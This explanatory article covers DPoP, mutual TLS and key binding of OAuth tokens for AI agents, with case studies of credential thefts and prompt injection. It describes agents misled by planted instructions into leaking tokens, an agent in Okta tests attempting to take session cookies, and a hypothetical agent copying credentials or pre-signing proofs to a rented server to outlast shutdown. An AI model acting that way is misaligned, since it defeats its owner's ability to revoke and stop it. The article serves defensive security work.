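# Key-bound tokens for AI agents: what DPoP, mutual TLS, secure hardware and attestation protect against

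## What is a bearer token, and what does it mean to bind a token to a key?

A bearer token is a string of characters that an online service accepts as a credential from whoever presents it. AI agents, programs in which an AI model decides on the next step and carries it out by calling other software, commonly hold these tokens so they can read a person's mail, change code or buy things on that person's behalf. A service accepts a key-bound token, also called a sender-constrained token, only from a party that can also prove it controls a particular secret key, so someone who copies the token but not the key can't use it. Engineers designed both kinds of token for ordinary applications. When an AI agent holds a key-bound token, how much the binding protects depends on who is trying to misuse the token and from where.

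### How an agent gets its access

Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book flights through an airline's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that the airline's computers accept from other programs). The crudest arrangement is to give the agent the traveller's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard for delegated access on the web, lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, usually in readable form, and can do everything the owner can do. The owner cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of these applications exposes everything the password protects.

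OAuth replaces the shared password with tokens and names four parties. The traveller is the resource owner, the agent is the client, and the airline's API is the resource server, which accepts tokens. The fourth party, the authorization server, issues the tokens, and either the airline or another company may run it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, has the same parts. The program on the agent's side is an OAuth client, the tool's server is a resource server, and the client must send its access token with every web request. Authorization is optional in that protocol, though, and a tool that runs as a local program should take its credentials from the environment it starts in.

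*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 2012 standard, describes the usual sequence, which runs as follows for the travel agent.

1. The agent sends the traveller's browser to the authorization server.
2. The traveller logs in there and approves the request. The agent never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a temporary code.
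4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and, if the authorization server chooses to issue one, a refresh token.
5. The agent presents the access token to the airline's API, which checks it and answers the request.

The access token has a scope, a list of what it permits. The traveller's agent might be allowed to search flights and create bookings but not to change the stored payment card. The token also expires, often within an hour or so. When it does, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the airline's API, and receives a new access token without involving the traveller. A refresh token can last a long time. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a server that keeps extending it as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Agents need refresh tokens more than most programs do. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that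 looks after the Model Context Protocol, points out that agents' tasks can run for long periods and across several systems.

All of these credentials sit in the agent process, which is the program the AI model drives and everything that program starts. The program can attach a token to each request without showing it to the model, although a model that can run commands and open files may be able to find the token.

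### Why a copy works as well as the original

Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion to Hardt's standard with the same main title, defined a bearer token as a token that every holder can use in the same ways, without having to prove possession of a key. In their sample request, the whole credential is one line, the word "Bearer" followed by the token. If a stranger finds that line in the travel agent's log file and uses it in a program on another continent, the airline's API receives the same characters it would have received from the agent. The airline might notice an unusual network address, but the bearer scheme does not require it to check.

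Weeden and Ho of IBM, writing for the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, call this "lift and shift", meaning that the thief lifts the credential from its original machine and uses it from another. They point out that refresh tokens are bearer tokens too, and often long-lived. But a client with its own credentials at the authorization server must also present those when it refreshes, so a copied refresh token is enough by itself only if the client has none. OAuth calls a client without credentials a public client, and programs that people install on their own machines are often public clients.

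Copies of a token can leak from many places. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the client's storage and a server's caches or logs, and recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, add flaws in underlying software, such as Heartbleed, a bug that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. They also describe a leak that even a careful client can't prevent. The client has to show its token to the resource server to use it, and a counterfeit or hacked server can keep the token and present it somewhere else.

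One remedy for that last case is to name the intended server in the token, so that every other server rejects it. The Model Context Protocol requires this "audience" check. The check doesn't stop a thief from using the travel agent's stolen token at the airline itself. To prevent that, the airline needs a way to tell the agent from the thief when both hold the same string.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and JSON Web Tokens

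A key pair is two large values that a program generates together. The private key stays secret, and the public key can be shared with anyone. The two are mathematically related, but at recommended key sizes nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key.

A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. Signing does not disclose the private key, whereas using a password or bearer token discloses it to the recipient. However, a signature can be copied, and it stays valid for its message indefinitely. To check that the sender controls the key now, a server therefore needs a signature over something new.

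A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. The hash of a public key, called a thumbprint, can therefore serve as a short name for the key. *JSON Web Key (JWK) Thumbprint* (Jones and Sakimura, 2015) defines how to compute it so that different programs get the same thumbprint for the same key. A program drops labels and any other fields that don't define the key, puts the remaining fields in a set order without spaces, and hashes the result. In the paper's worked example, which uses the common hash function SHA-256, a public key several hundred characters long has a 43-character thumbprint.

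A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a common format for signed statements. JSON is a plain way of writing named values, and a signed JWT has three parts: a header that names the signature method, a payload of statements known as claims, and the issuer's signature over both. Anyone who holds the token can read it unless the issuer also encrypts it, and any change to it makes the signature invalid. An access token can be a JWT or a random string that the resource server looks up through the authorization server. The client is not supposed to interpret either kind.

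### Binding the token to a key

Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig (2016), in *Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, standardised the general way to connect a token with a key. The issuer adds a claim named "cnf", short for confirmation, that identifies the key. The claim can hold the full public key or a short identifier such as a thumbprint. The payload of the travel agent's token might then look like this, with Jones and Sakimura's example thumbprint in the last entry and times in seconds since the start of 1970:

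```
{
  "iss": "airline-login-server",
  "aud": "airline-booking-api",
  "sub": "customer-40817",
  "scope": "search-flights create-bookings",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796475600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "NzbLsXh8uDCcd-6MNwXF4W_7noWXFZAfHkxZsRGC9Xs" }
}
```

A bearer token could contain every entry above except the last: who issued the token, which server it is for, on whose behalf it is used, what it permits, and the hour in which it is valid. The last entry adds a condition on the sender. The parties set up and use the binding as follows.

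1. The agent generates a key pair and sends the public key to the authorization server.
2. The authorization server writes the thumbprint of that key into the token, signs the token and returns it.
3. The agent sends the token to the airline's API together with its public key and a signature over something fresh, for instance a nonce, an unpredictable value that the API has just chosen.
4. The API checks the authorization server's signature on the token, computes the thumbprint of the public key it has received, compares that with the thumbprint in the token, and checks the fresh signature against the same public key. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

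If any of these checks is missing, a thief can use a stolen token. Without the authorization server's signature, the thief could change the thumbprint in the token to that of a key they hold. Without the comparison of thumbprints, they could sign with any key. Without the fresh value, they could copy an old signature along with the token and send both.

Engineers call the agent's part in this "proof of possession". The client can give the proof with each request, as in DPoP, where it signs a small statement about the request, or when it opens a connection, as in mutual TLS. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, standardised the second method. There, the "cnf" claim holds the hash of a certificate instead of the hash of a bare key. The resource server still compares two hashes and rejects the request if they differ.

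The "cnf" claim protects a token only at servers that enforce it. Jones and colleagues caution that a recipient might not understand the claim, and a server that ignores it will accept a key-bound token from anyone who presents it, just as it would a bearer token. The 2026 draft of OAuth 2.1 recommends that authorization and resource servers use sender-constrained tokens but does not require it. Binding also does not change what the token permits, so an agent with permission to create bookings can still create a bad one with a valid signature.

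### Three threats, and the difference between copying and using

Most of the standards are meant to protect against an outside thief. The thief doesn't control the travel agent and has only what leaks from it: a token in a log, in a stolen backup, or in the memory of a server that the agent once called.

A misled agent is a different problem. While comparing hotels, the travel agent may read a web page where someone has planted instructions for AI models, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model follows them, the attacker directs a process that holds genuine credentials. The planted text might tell the agent to send its token to some address or to book a particular room.

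The remaining threat is an agent that tries to take its access elsewhere. For example, the travel agent might copy its credentials to a rented server so that it could keep making bookings after its owner switched it off. A thief has to break in first, but the agent process already holds the token, can ask for signatures, and may be able to run any code it writes.

What binding achieves against each of them turns on what they do with the credential, and there are three things to do with it.

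| Act | Bearer token | Key-bound token whose private key cannot be copied |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the token and use it from another machine | Works until the token expires or someone revokes it | Fails, because the other machine cannot sign |
| Use the token in place, from inside the agent process | Works | Works |
| Let another machine use it through the agent process | Works | Works for as long as the agent process signs or forwards requests |

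The heading of the last column rests on the large assumption that someone who steals the token does not also get the private key. If the key is an ordinary file, anyone who can read the file can copy it along with the token and use the pair from anywhere. This is why there is interest in non-exportable keys, which software can use for signing but cannot read, and in the secure hardware that often holds them.

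Even then, an attacker can use the key without copying it. Fett and colleagues considered a similar problem, in which malicious code gets into a web page, runs as part of the client and can use the key to sign anything. They thought there was most likely no feasible defence at the level where DPoP works, other than keeping the code out, and declared the case out of scope. Weeden and Ho describe the same limit for browser sessions, where malware on a device may be able to use a key that it cannot export.

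Access through the agent process falls between copying a secret and using it. Another computer sends the travel agent a request, the agent process signs it and passes it on, and the reply returns the same way. No secret leaves the machine, but someone elsewhere has the traveller's access while the arrangement lasts. That access can even outlast the connection. Fett and colleagues describe malicious code that signs proofs dated in the future and sends them away with the token, to be used later without the client. A server can block this by requiring each proof to include a nonce the server chooses, since nobody can sign a value in advance if they can't predict it. The other computer then has to return to the agent process for every new nonce.

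An outside thief with only a leaked token is limited to the act in the first row of the table. An agent can be tricked into any of the three acts, and an agent trying to move its own access can choose among them.

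## How have the credentials of AI agents been copied, and which thefts would key binding have stopped?

Many AI agents hold credentials that the standards for key binding do not cover. An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reaches each outside service through an MCP server, a program that turns the model's requests into calls to, for example, a database or a company's chat system. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model read the instructions in each to find out which kinds of credentials developers use. About 88% of the servers needed credentials for the services they called. About 53% used API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived fixed strings that people rarely replace, and about 8.5% used OAuth.

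The figures are rough because around 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, the sample leaned towards popular projects, and the model could not classify the credentials of 26.4% of the servers. Skverer, whose employer, Astrix, sells software for managing such credentials, doubts that the model classified the 88% correctly. But even if all of the servers with unclassified credentials used OAuth, fixed strings would still be more common than OAuth.

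According to Skverer, 79% of the servers that need an API key take it from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. People often write the key into a configuration file first, and some of those files end up in public. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked credentials, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them still worked. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working ones and database connection strings 14%, according to GitGuardian's full report. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell people to paste the key straight into the file. Another reason, according to the security firm Trail of Bits in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), is that many outside services do not support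 OAuth, so the tools have to ask for API keys. Leaked credentials can also stay useful for years. More than 64% of those that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

DPoP and mutual TLS could not have protected these API keys. An API key has no "cnf" claim, and the service requires only the key, so the service would first have to switch to tokens it can bind. The verdicts below therefore assume that the stolen credential was a key-bound token and that the service enforced the binding.

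### Malware on developers' machines

In late August 2025, attackers stole the token that the developers of Nx, a popular build tool, used to publish new versions. They used it to put malicious versions on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The malware collected credentials from machines that installed these versions and, where it could create a repository under the victim's GitHub account, posted them there publicly. GitGuardian, in *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), found 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half the credentials still worked. GitGuardian's summary counts each repository as one machine, although a victim who ran the malware twice could have two repositories. The security company Wiz, in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, reported over 1,700 users with leaked credentials.

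The thieves then used the GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and 82,901 further credentials. The thieves reached the accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address, so they were using copies of the tokens on their own machines.

Key binding would have stopped this second stage if the malware could not copy the private key. Keeping the key in an ordinary file would have made little difference, because the malware was already collecting the private keys developers use to log in to remote computers. The first stage is harder to prevent because the malware used each victim's GitHub token on the victim's own machine, where it could probably have obtained signatures too.

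Key binding would also have made the leaked GitHub tokens useless from the start to anyone who copied them without their keys. Wiz found that almost 90% of the tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories that contained them, and almost 80% worked a day and a half later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Access tokens that lasted an hour would also have limited how long the thieves had access, unless they had usable refresh tokens.

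The Nx malware also looked for secrets by starting any AI coding agent it found on the machine and asking it to list promising files. It took most of the credentials without the agents' help. Wiz found that the agents' searches led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases, and that about 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. Some agents refused the request. In GitGuardian's data, agents produced the list on 95 of 366 targeted machines.

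A few weeks later, a self-replicating program, or worm, known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm by a similar route. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that it infected over 500 packages. The worm searched for GitHub tokens and cloud API keys, sent out any it found, and then published infected versions of other packages in the developer's name.

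The worm came back in November 2025. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data this second wave exposed, and 3,760 still worked when checked. The working secrets included 581 personal access tokens and 386 OAuth tokens for GitHub. Of the 6,943 machines GitGuardian identified, 59% were automated build servers, which compile and test code unattended. By August 2026, the worm's successors were searching for agents' credentials in particular. GitGuardian (2026) reported a wave that reached more than 800 packages and searched 469 locations for secrets, up from 189 in an earlier version. The new locations included files belonging to the AI agents Cursor, OpenClaw and OpenAI Codex.

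Key binding would have stopped only part of this. The worm spread by publishing from the machines it had infected, and it could normally have used a non-exportable key on such a machine as easily as the developer could. But the attackers could not have used the tokens later from their own computers. Binding would also have stopped the malware in the November wave from using one victim's stolen token to upload the secrets of another victim who had no GitHub login. The same wave tried to leave the attackers a way to run commands on infected machines, which would have let them use a bound token there for as long as the machine stayed infected, although GitGuardian saw no real attempt to run commands this way.

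A related attack in May 2026 got round a defence that resembles binding in some ways. TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications, published through a build job on GitHub, and npm accepted a short-lived token that GitHub issued to that job. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the attackers took the token from the build machine's memory while the job was running. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, so the token's short lifetime didn't help. Binding would probably not have stopped the attack either, because a private key in the same memory could have leaked with the token, and the attackers' code might have been able to use a better-protected key without copying it.

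### Tokens in a vendor's cloud

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to handle sales enquiries. Customers can connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth tokens, which Drift's owner, Salesloft, held. As SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out, anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud systems could therefore also reach the customers' Salesforce data, a risk most customers had probably never considered.

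In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce instances, then searched it for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google accounts. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped.

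David Bradbury, head of security at Okta, which sells login software, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central issue in the attack. Whether it would have depends on how Drift stored its private keys. According to Salesloft's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the thieves got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there. If Drift had kept its private keys in the same place as ordinary data, the thieves could have taken the keys as well as the tokens. If the keys had been non-exportable, the thieves would have had to get signatures through Drift's systems, and they would have lost access when Salesloft shut them out. In that case, binding would have shortened the theft and made it easier to contain, but might not have prevented it.

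Tyler McLellan, one of Google's investigators, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. If they used that first token from outside Salesloft's systems, binding it to a key they could not copy would have kept them from reaching the others.

The thieves tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's own Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This was close to a real test of the principle behind key binding, because an address list also makes the server check who is sending the token. The list is weaker in one way, since anyone who can send traffic from an approved address gets through, but it works with existing tokens. This is Okta's account of its own defences, though the company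 did match the attempts in its logs with signs of the attack that Google had published.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that in the vast majority of the account takeovers Okta's investigators studied, attackers used stolen credentials from network locations that were unusual for the account's owner. This suggests that attackers normally copy credentials and use them elsewhere. Those credentials would include passwords as well as tokens, so the finding doesn't show what share of takeovers key-bound tokens would prevent.

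### Attacks that did not need a stolen token

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an outsider could get private data from an agent without stealing its credentials. Its report *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers planted instructions in an issue, a kind of public comment on a project, and the agent read it and disclosed data from the user's private repositories. This was a demonstration, with no known victims. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack did not rely on a bug in the server, because the agent could already read the private repositories through the user's account.

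Key binding would have made no difference here, because the legitimate agent process sent every request with its own valid token and could have signed each one correctly. A token limited to the public repository would have helped, because the agent would have had nothing private to disclose, whatever instructions the planted text contained.

The phishing service EvilTokens got round the protection in another way, by having the victim approve a token for the attacker. Criminals rent the service through the messaging app Telegram and use it against people with Microsoft 365 accounts. It abuses a login method meant for devices that are awkward to type on, such as smart TVs and printers, in which the device shows a short code and the user enters it on a separate screen. The victim logs in on the real Microsoft page and passes the usual second check, such as a code from a phone, and Microsoft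 then issues the tokens to the attacker. Researchers have seen the service in active attacks since at least February 2026, according to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET. In Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026), security researchers link it to a notable rise in this kind of phishing.

Here the attacker is the OAuth client, and the client supplies the public key, so Microsoft would have bound the token to the attacker's key. The binding would have worked as designed, protecting the attacker's token from other thieves. An agent that can start its own login might get a token in a similar way, which is a form of key substitution. Such access can also be long-lasting. *ARToken*, by the networking company Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a related service with more than 80 API endpoints, some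 of them for keeping access to an account after the first login.

### Agents that give credentials away or take them

Okta's researchers tested how well agents protect the credentials they hold. Okta's *Phishing the agent* covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that people connect to their files, messages and online accounts. In one test, an agent whose memory had been reset was tricked into sending a screenshot that showed an OAuth token, according to daily.dev's *AI agents can bypass guardrails and put credentials at risk*, a summary of press coverage of the research.

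This is the clearest case for binding, because the picture showed the token but no private key. Binding would protect less if the agent could also open the key file, since whoever tricked the agent once might ask it for the key next.

In the tests, the researchers also saw an agent try to take session cookies to get past a login. A session cookie is the string a website gives a browser after the user logs in, and on most sites it works as a bearer token. Binding the agent's OAuth tokens to a key would not have protected the cookies, which the website would have had to bind separately. According to Okta, the researchers also saw an agent do something nobody had asked it to do.

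The cookie attempt, made during a test, is the only case here in which an agent seems to have sought a credential on its own initiative. Outsiders carried out all the large thefts. In the GitHub demonstration and the screenshot test, someone misled the agent.

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were serious, but they add little evidence that agents copy their own credentials to another machine to keep using them. Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape the test environment in any of the incidents it had disclosed by July.

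There is good evidence that people steal agents' credentials, some evidence that people can mislead agents into giving up secrets or private data, and very little evidence that agents move their own credentials elsewhere. The lack of known cases of the last kind is weak reassurance, though. A server can't tell a copied bearer token from the original, and an agent often has ordinary reasons to open the file that contains its token, so an owner who checked the logs might notice nothing wrong.

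## How does DPoP tie each request to a key?

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) requires the client to sign a small statement about every web request it makes with its token. The client sends this statement, called the DPoP proof, in a header, one of the labelled lines at the start of the request.

Fett and colleagues published the DPoP standard as RFC 9449 in 2023. They put the signature in the request itself so that DPoP would also work where it is awkward to bind a token to the network connection, as mutual TLS does. One case they had in mind was programs that people install on their own devices, and many AI agents are such programs.

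### Getting a key-bound token

Before the travel agent can call the airline's API, it has to obtain a token for its key.

1. The agent generates a key pair, using one of the signature methods that the authorization server accepts.
2. After the traveller has logged in and approved the request, the agent sends the temporary code from the login to the authorization server, together with a proof. This proof contains the agent's public key and names the address that issues tokens. (The agent can also name its key at the start of the login, so that nobody with a different key can redeem the code.)
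3. The authorization server checks the proof and records the thumbprint of the public key with the new access token, as the "jkt" entry of the "cnf" claim if the token is a JWT. If the token is a random string, the airline's API receives the same entry when it looks the token up.
4. The authorization server returns the token and labels its type "DPoP". If the label is "Bearer", the access token has no binding, and a client that needs the protection must discard the response.

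The authorization server accepts whatever public key the client offers. The DPoP proof shows that the client can sign with the matching private key but not where the client stores that key, so the server can't distinguish a key in an ordinary file from one in secure hardware.

Whether a refresh token is bound to the DPoP key depends on the type of client. If the travel agent is a public client, which has no credentials, the authorization server must bind the refresh token to the same key, and the agent has to send a proof made with that key every time it refreshes. If the agent has credentials, the server asks for those instead and doesn't bind the refresh token to the key. The agent can then change keys without making the traveller log in again. But a thief who gets both the refresh token and the client's credentials can obtain access tokens bound to the thief's own key.

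A server can also bind a public client's refresh token while still issuing ordinary bearer access tokens. This protects the longer-lived credential even if the airline's API does not yet support DPoP.

### One proof, field by field

The listing below is a decoded proof for a request to create a booking. The key, identifier, token hash and nonce come from examples by Fett and colleagues. A real "htu" value would begin with "https".

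```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {
    "kty": "EC",
    "crv": "P-256",
    "x": "l8tFrhx-34tV3hRICRDY9zCkDlpBhF42UQUfWVAWBFs",
    "y": "9VE4jf_Ok_o64zbTTlcuNJajHmt6v9TDVrU0CdvGRDA"
  }
}
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "api.airline.example/bookings",
  "iat": 1796472300,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo",
  "nonce": "eyJ7S_zG.eyJH0-Z.HX4w-7v"
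}
```

The upper block is the header of the JWT and the lower block is its payload.

| Field | Contents | Attack it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| typ | The fixed value "dpop+jwt" | Passing off something the agent signed for another purpose as a proof |
| alg | The signature method | Sending a proof marked as needing no signature, or one made with a method whose checking key can also sign |
| jwk | The agent's public key | Signing with some other key, which would have a different thumbprint |
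| jti | A random identifier, new for every proof | Using the same proof twice |
| htm | The HTTP method, such as GET to read data or POST to submit it | Using a proof for reading data to change something |
| htu | The address of the request, up to any question mark | Using the proof at another server, or for another function of the same API |
| iat | The time of signing, as the client gives it | Using an old proof |
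| ath | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token |
| nonce | A value the server chose recently | Using a proof signed long in advance |

The proof in the token request has no "ath", because the agent has no access token yet. A proof needs a nonce only if the server has sent one.

The "ath" hash ties each proof to one access token, which matters when a client uses the same key for several tokens. Suppose a travel service holds tokens for two customers, Anna and Ben, and uses one key for both. Without the hash, someone who had captured a proof made for Anna's token and also had a copy of Ben's token could send them together and act on Ben's account. The hash also means that the client needs new proofs whenever it gets a new access token, even for the same customer.

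### The server's twelve checks

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks that a server must make, in any order. They fall into five groups.

- Form (five checks). The request has exactly one DPoP header, which contains a single well-formed JWT. That JWT has all the required fields and the right "typ", and its "jwk" field does not include a private key.
- Signature (two checks). The server accepts the signature method, and the signature matches the public key in the proof.
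- Request (two checks). The method and the address in the proof match those of the request that carries it.
- Freshness (two checks). The nonce matches if the server has supplied one, and the proof's age is within the limit the server allows.
- Token (one check in two parts). The hash in "ath" matches the access token, and the thumbprint recorded for the token matches the public key in the proof.

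Only the last group of checks connects the proof with the token. Anyone can generate a new key pair and make a proof that passes the others.

The list does not include looking up the "jti" identifier to see whether the server has received the proof before. Fett and colleagues leave this lookup optional, so a server can make all twelve checks and still accept the same proof twice.

### Three thefts that fail

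Suppose a thief finds the travel agent's access token in a log file and nothing else. If the thief sends the token without a proof, the airline's API rejects the request. If the thief generates a key and signs a proof with it, the key's thumbprint doesn't match the one bound to the token, and the API can reply with the error "Invalid DPoP key binding". The thief might instead present the token as a bearer token. A server that supports both bearer and DPoP-bound tokens must refuse this, but a server without DPoP support would probably accept it.

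Suppose the log also contains the proof, and the thief reads it ten minutes later and resends the original request. The signature, address and token hash are correct, but the proof is too old. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting proofs for only seconds or minutes. A copy sent within that time will succeed unless the server stores the identifiers of recent proofs and rejects repeats.

If an agent is misled about the address and sends its token and a fresh proof to a counterfeit airline site, the site could immediately forward both to the real airline. The airline would reject them because the proof's "htu" field contains the counterfeit site's address. The site can't pose as the airline's real address because it has no valid certificate for that address, so the agent's software would refuse the connection. The airline would also reject a proof for searching flights if it were used to create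 a booking, provided the API has a separate address for each.

An API that handles 5,000 requests a second and accepts proofs for 60 seconds has to store 300,000 identifiers at a time, which takes under 10 MB of memory if it keeps a 32-byte hash of each. Sharing the identifiers between machines is harder. A busy API usually runs on many machines behind one address, and if a copy of a proof reaches a different machine from the original, that machine can detect it only by checking a list that all of them share. It has to do this for every request before answering. Fett and colleagues accept that, for this reason, strict enforcement is not always feasible.

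Under strict enforcement, the server may also treat an honest client's retry as a replay, for example when an agent's connection drops and it repeats a harmless request such as a flight search. Fett and colleagues therefore recommend signing a new proof for every retry.

### Proofs signed in advance

The client sets the time in a proof. *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, part of the documentation for the widely used Java framework Spring, includes sample code in which one line fills in the current time. A program could fill in a later time instead, and the signature would still be valid.

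A client can therefore sign proofs in advance for another machine to use later without the private key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer and takes them to another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. They write that the exchange then demonstrates possession of a proof, not of the key. An agent could likewise sign proofs and send them to a rented server before its owner switched the agent off.

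Rejecting proofs dated in the future does not prevent this, because whoever holds them can wait until they become valid. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025), a stricter version of OAuth for banks and other sensitive services, requires authorization servers to reject JWTs dated more than 60 seconds ahead. The rule is meant to handle inaccurate clocks. A proof dated 3 p.m. passes at 3 p.m., even if the client signed it at noon.

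How long a stock of proofs lasts depends on the server's settings. Suppose the access token is valid from noon to 1 p.m., and the airline's API accepts each proof for 60 seconds from its date and does not use nonces. A proof dated 12:00 works until 12:01, one dated 12:01 works until 12:02, and so on, so sixty proofs cover the hour for one method and one address. If the API does not track proof identifiers, the other machine can use each proof any number of times within its minute.

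If the server tracks identifiers, the other machine needs a separate proof for each request, but this is not much of an obstacle. One request a second for an hour takes 3,600 proofs. A proof like the one above is a little over 500 characters without the nonce, so all 3,600 would fit in less than 2 MB.

The agent has to know each address in advance, which is easy for "/bookings" but harder for an address that includes a booking number the airline has not yet assigned.

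The "ath" field limits how long a stock of pre-signed proofs can last. The agent can't compute the hash of a token that doesn't exist yet, so every proof it signs for the airline's API becomes useless when the current token expires. The stock lasts at most an hour if the token does, but 1,440 proofs would cover a whole day if the token were valid that long. This is why Fett and colleagues advise servers that do not use nonces to keep access tokens short-lived.

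If the agent is a public client, also taking the refresh token does not extend the time. The other machine could use proofs signed in advance for the authorization server to get a new access token, but it could not use that token because it would have no proofs containing the token's hash and no way to make any.

### Server nonces

A server can prevent most of this by requiring a nonce in each proof. The exchange works as follows at the airline's API.

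1. The agent sends a request with an ordinary proof.
2. The API refuses it with the error "use_dpop_nonce" and sends a nonce.
3. The agent signs a new proof that includes the nonce and repeats the request.
4. The API checks the nonce and answers. It can include the next nonce in its reply, so the agent doesn't need another refused request to get one.

Each server issues its own nonces, and the agent keeps using the latest one until the server replaces it. Once the API has supplied a nonce, it must not accept proofs without one, or an attacker could leave the nonce out. A nonce can also contain the server's time, which lets the server judge a proof's age without relying on the client's clock.

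Suppose the airline's nonces expire after 60 seconds. At noon the agent can sign any number of proofs with the current nonce, but they all stop working within about a minute. It can't sign a proof for 12:05 because that nonce doesn't exist yet. To keep its access for the hour, the other machine would have to return to the agent process about 60 times for new signatures, and it would lose access within about a minute of the owner stopping that process. If the server accepts each nonce only once, the agent can't sign even a minute's worth of proofs in advance, because every request needs its own nonce and signature.

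For an owner who wants an agent's access to stay on one machine, requiring a nonce can therefore shorten leftover access from as much as the full life of the token to about a minute. The server decides whether to require one, so the owner can't switch it on. Nonces are optional in RFC 9449 and for servers in FAPI 2.0, although FAPI 2.0 clients must support them.

### What the signature leaves out

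A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request, but not the query (the part of an address after a question mark, which often holds search terms), the other headers or the body. For the travel agent, the unsigned body of a booking request would contain the flight, the passenger's name and perhaps the price. The signature does cover the token, through the proof's "ath" field, even though the token travels in an unsigned header.

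Fett and colleagues deliberately left the rest of the request out of the proof. To sign a whole request, the client and server would have to agree on a standard form for it, character by character, which they considered substantially difficult for HTTP messages. DPoP instead relies on TLS, the encryption behind ordinary secure web connections, to stop anyone from altering a request in transit. Developers can add fields to the proof, such as a hash of the body, if both sides agree on them.

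The gap matters when an attacker gets hold of a proof that still works. Fett, Tonge and Heenan warn that the attacker could attach it to a payment request with a different amount or destination account. Likewise, if the agent signs a stock of proofs for "/bookings" in advance, the other machine can use them to make any bookings, including for flights the agent didn't know about when it signed.

The FAPI profile suggests short-lived nonces, identifier tracking, mutual TLS, or FAPI Message Signing, a companion standard under which the client signs the request itself. Each adds complexity or reduces speed. Fett, Tonge and Heenan think many services may not need any of them, because the attacker must be able to read requests that TLS normally hides.

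### What formal analyses have proved

In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol and an attacker mathematically and try to prove that no sequence of messages lets the attacker reach a forbidden result. Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele analyzed FAPI 2.0 this way in *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0* (2024), at the invitation of the OpenID Foundation, the industry body that publishes the protocol. To their knowledge, theirs was the first formal analysis to include DPoP.

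The OpenID Foundation (2025) had already set out what the attacker could do in its attacker model for FAPI 2.0, which assumes very powerful attackers who can read some messages that should be encrypted. The attacker in the analysis controls the network, so it can intercept, block and alter messages, and it can take over other participants. It can also read requests to resource servers in full, including the token and the proof, but it cannot break the cryptography.

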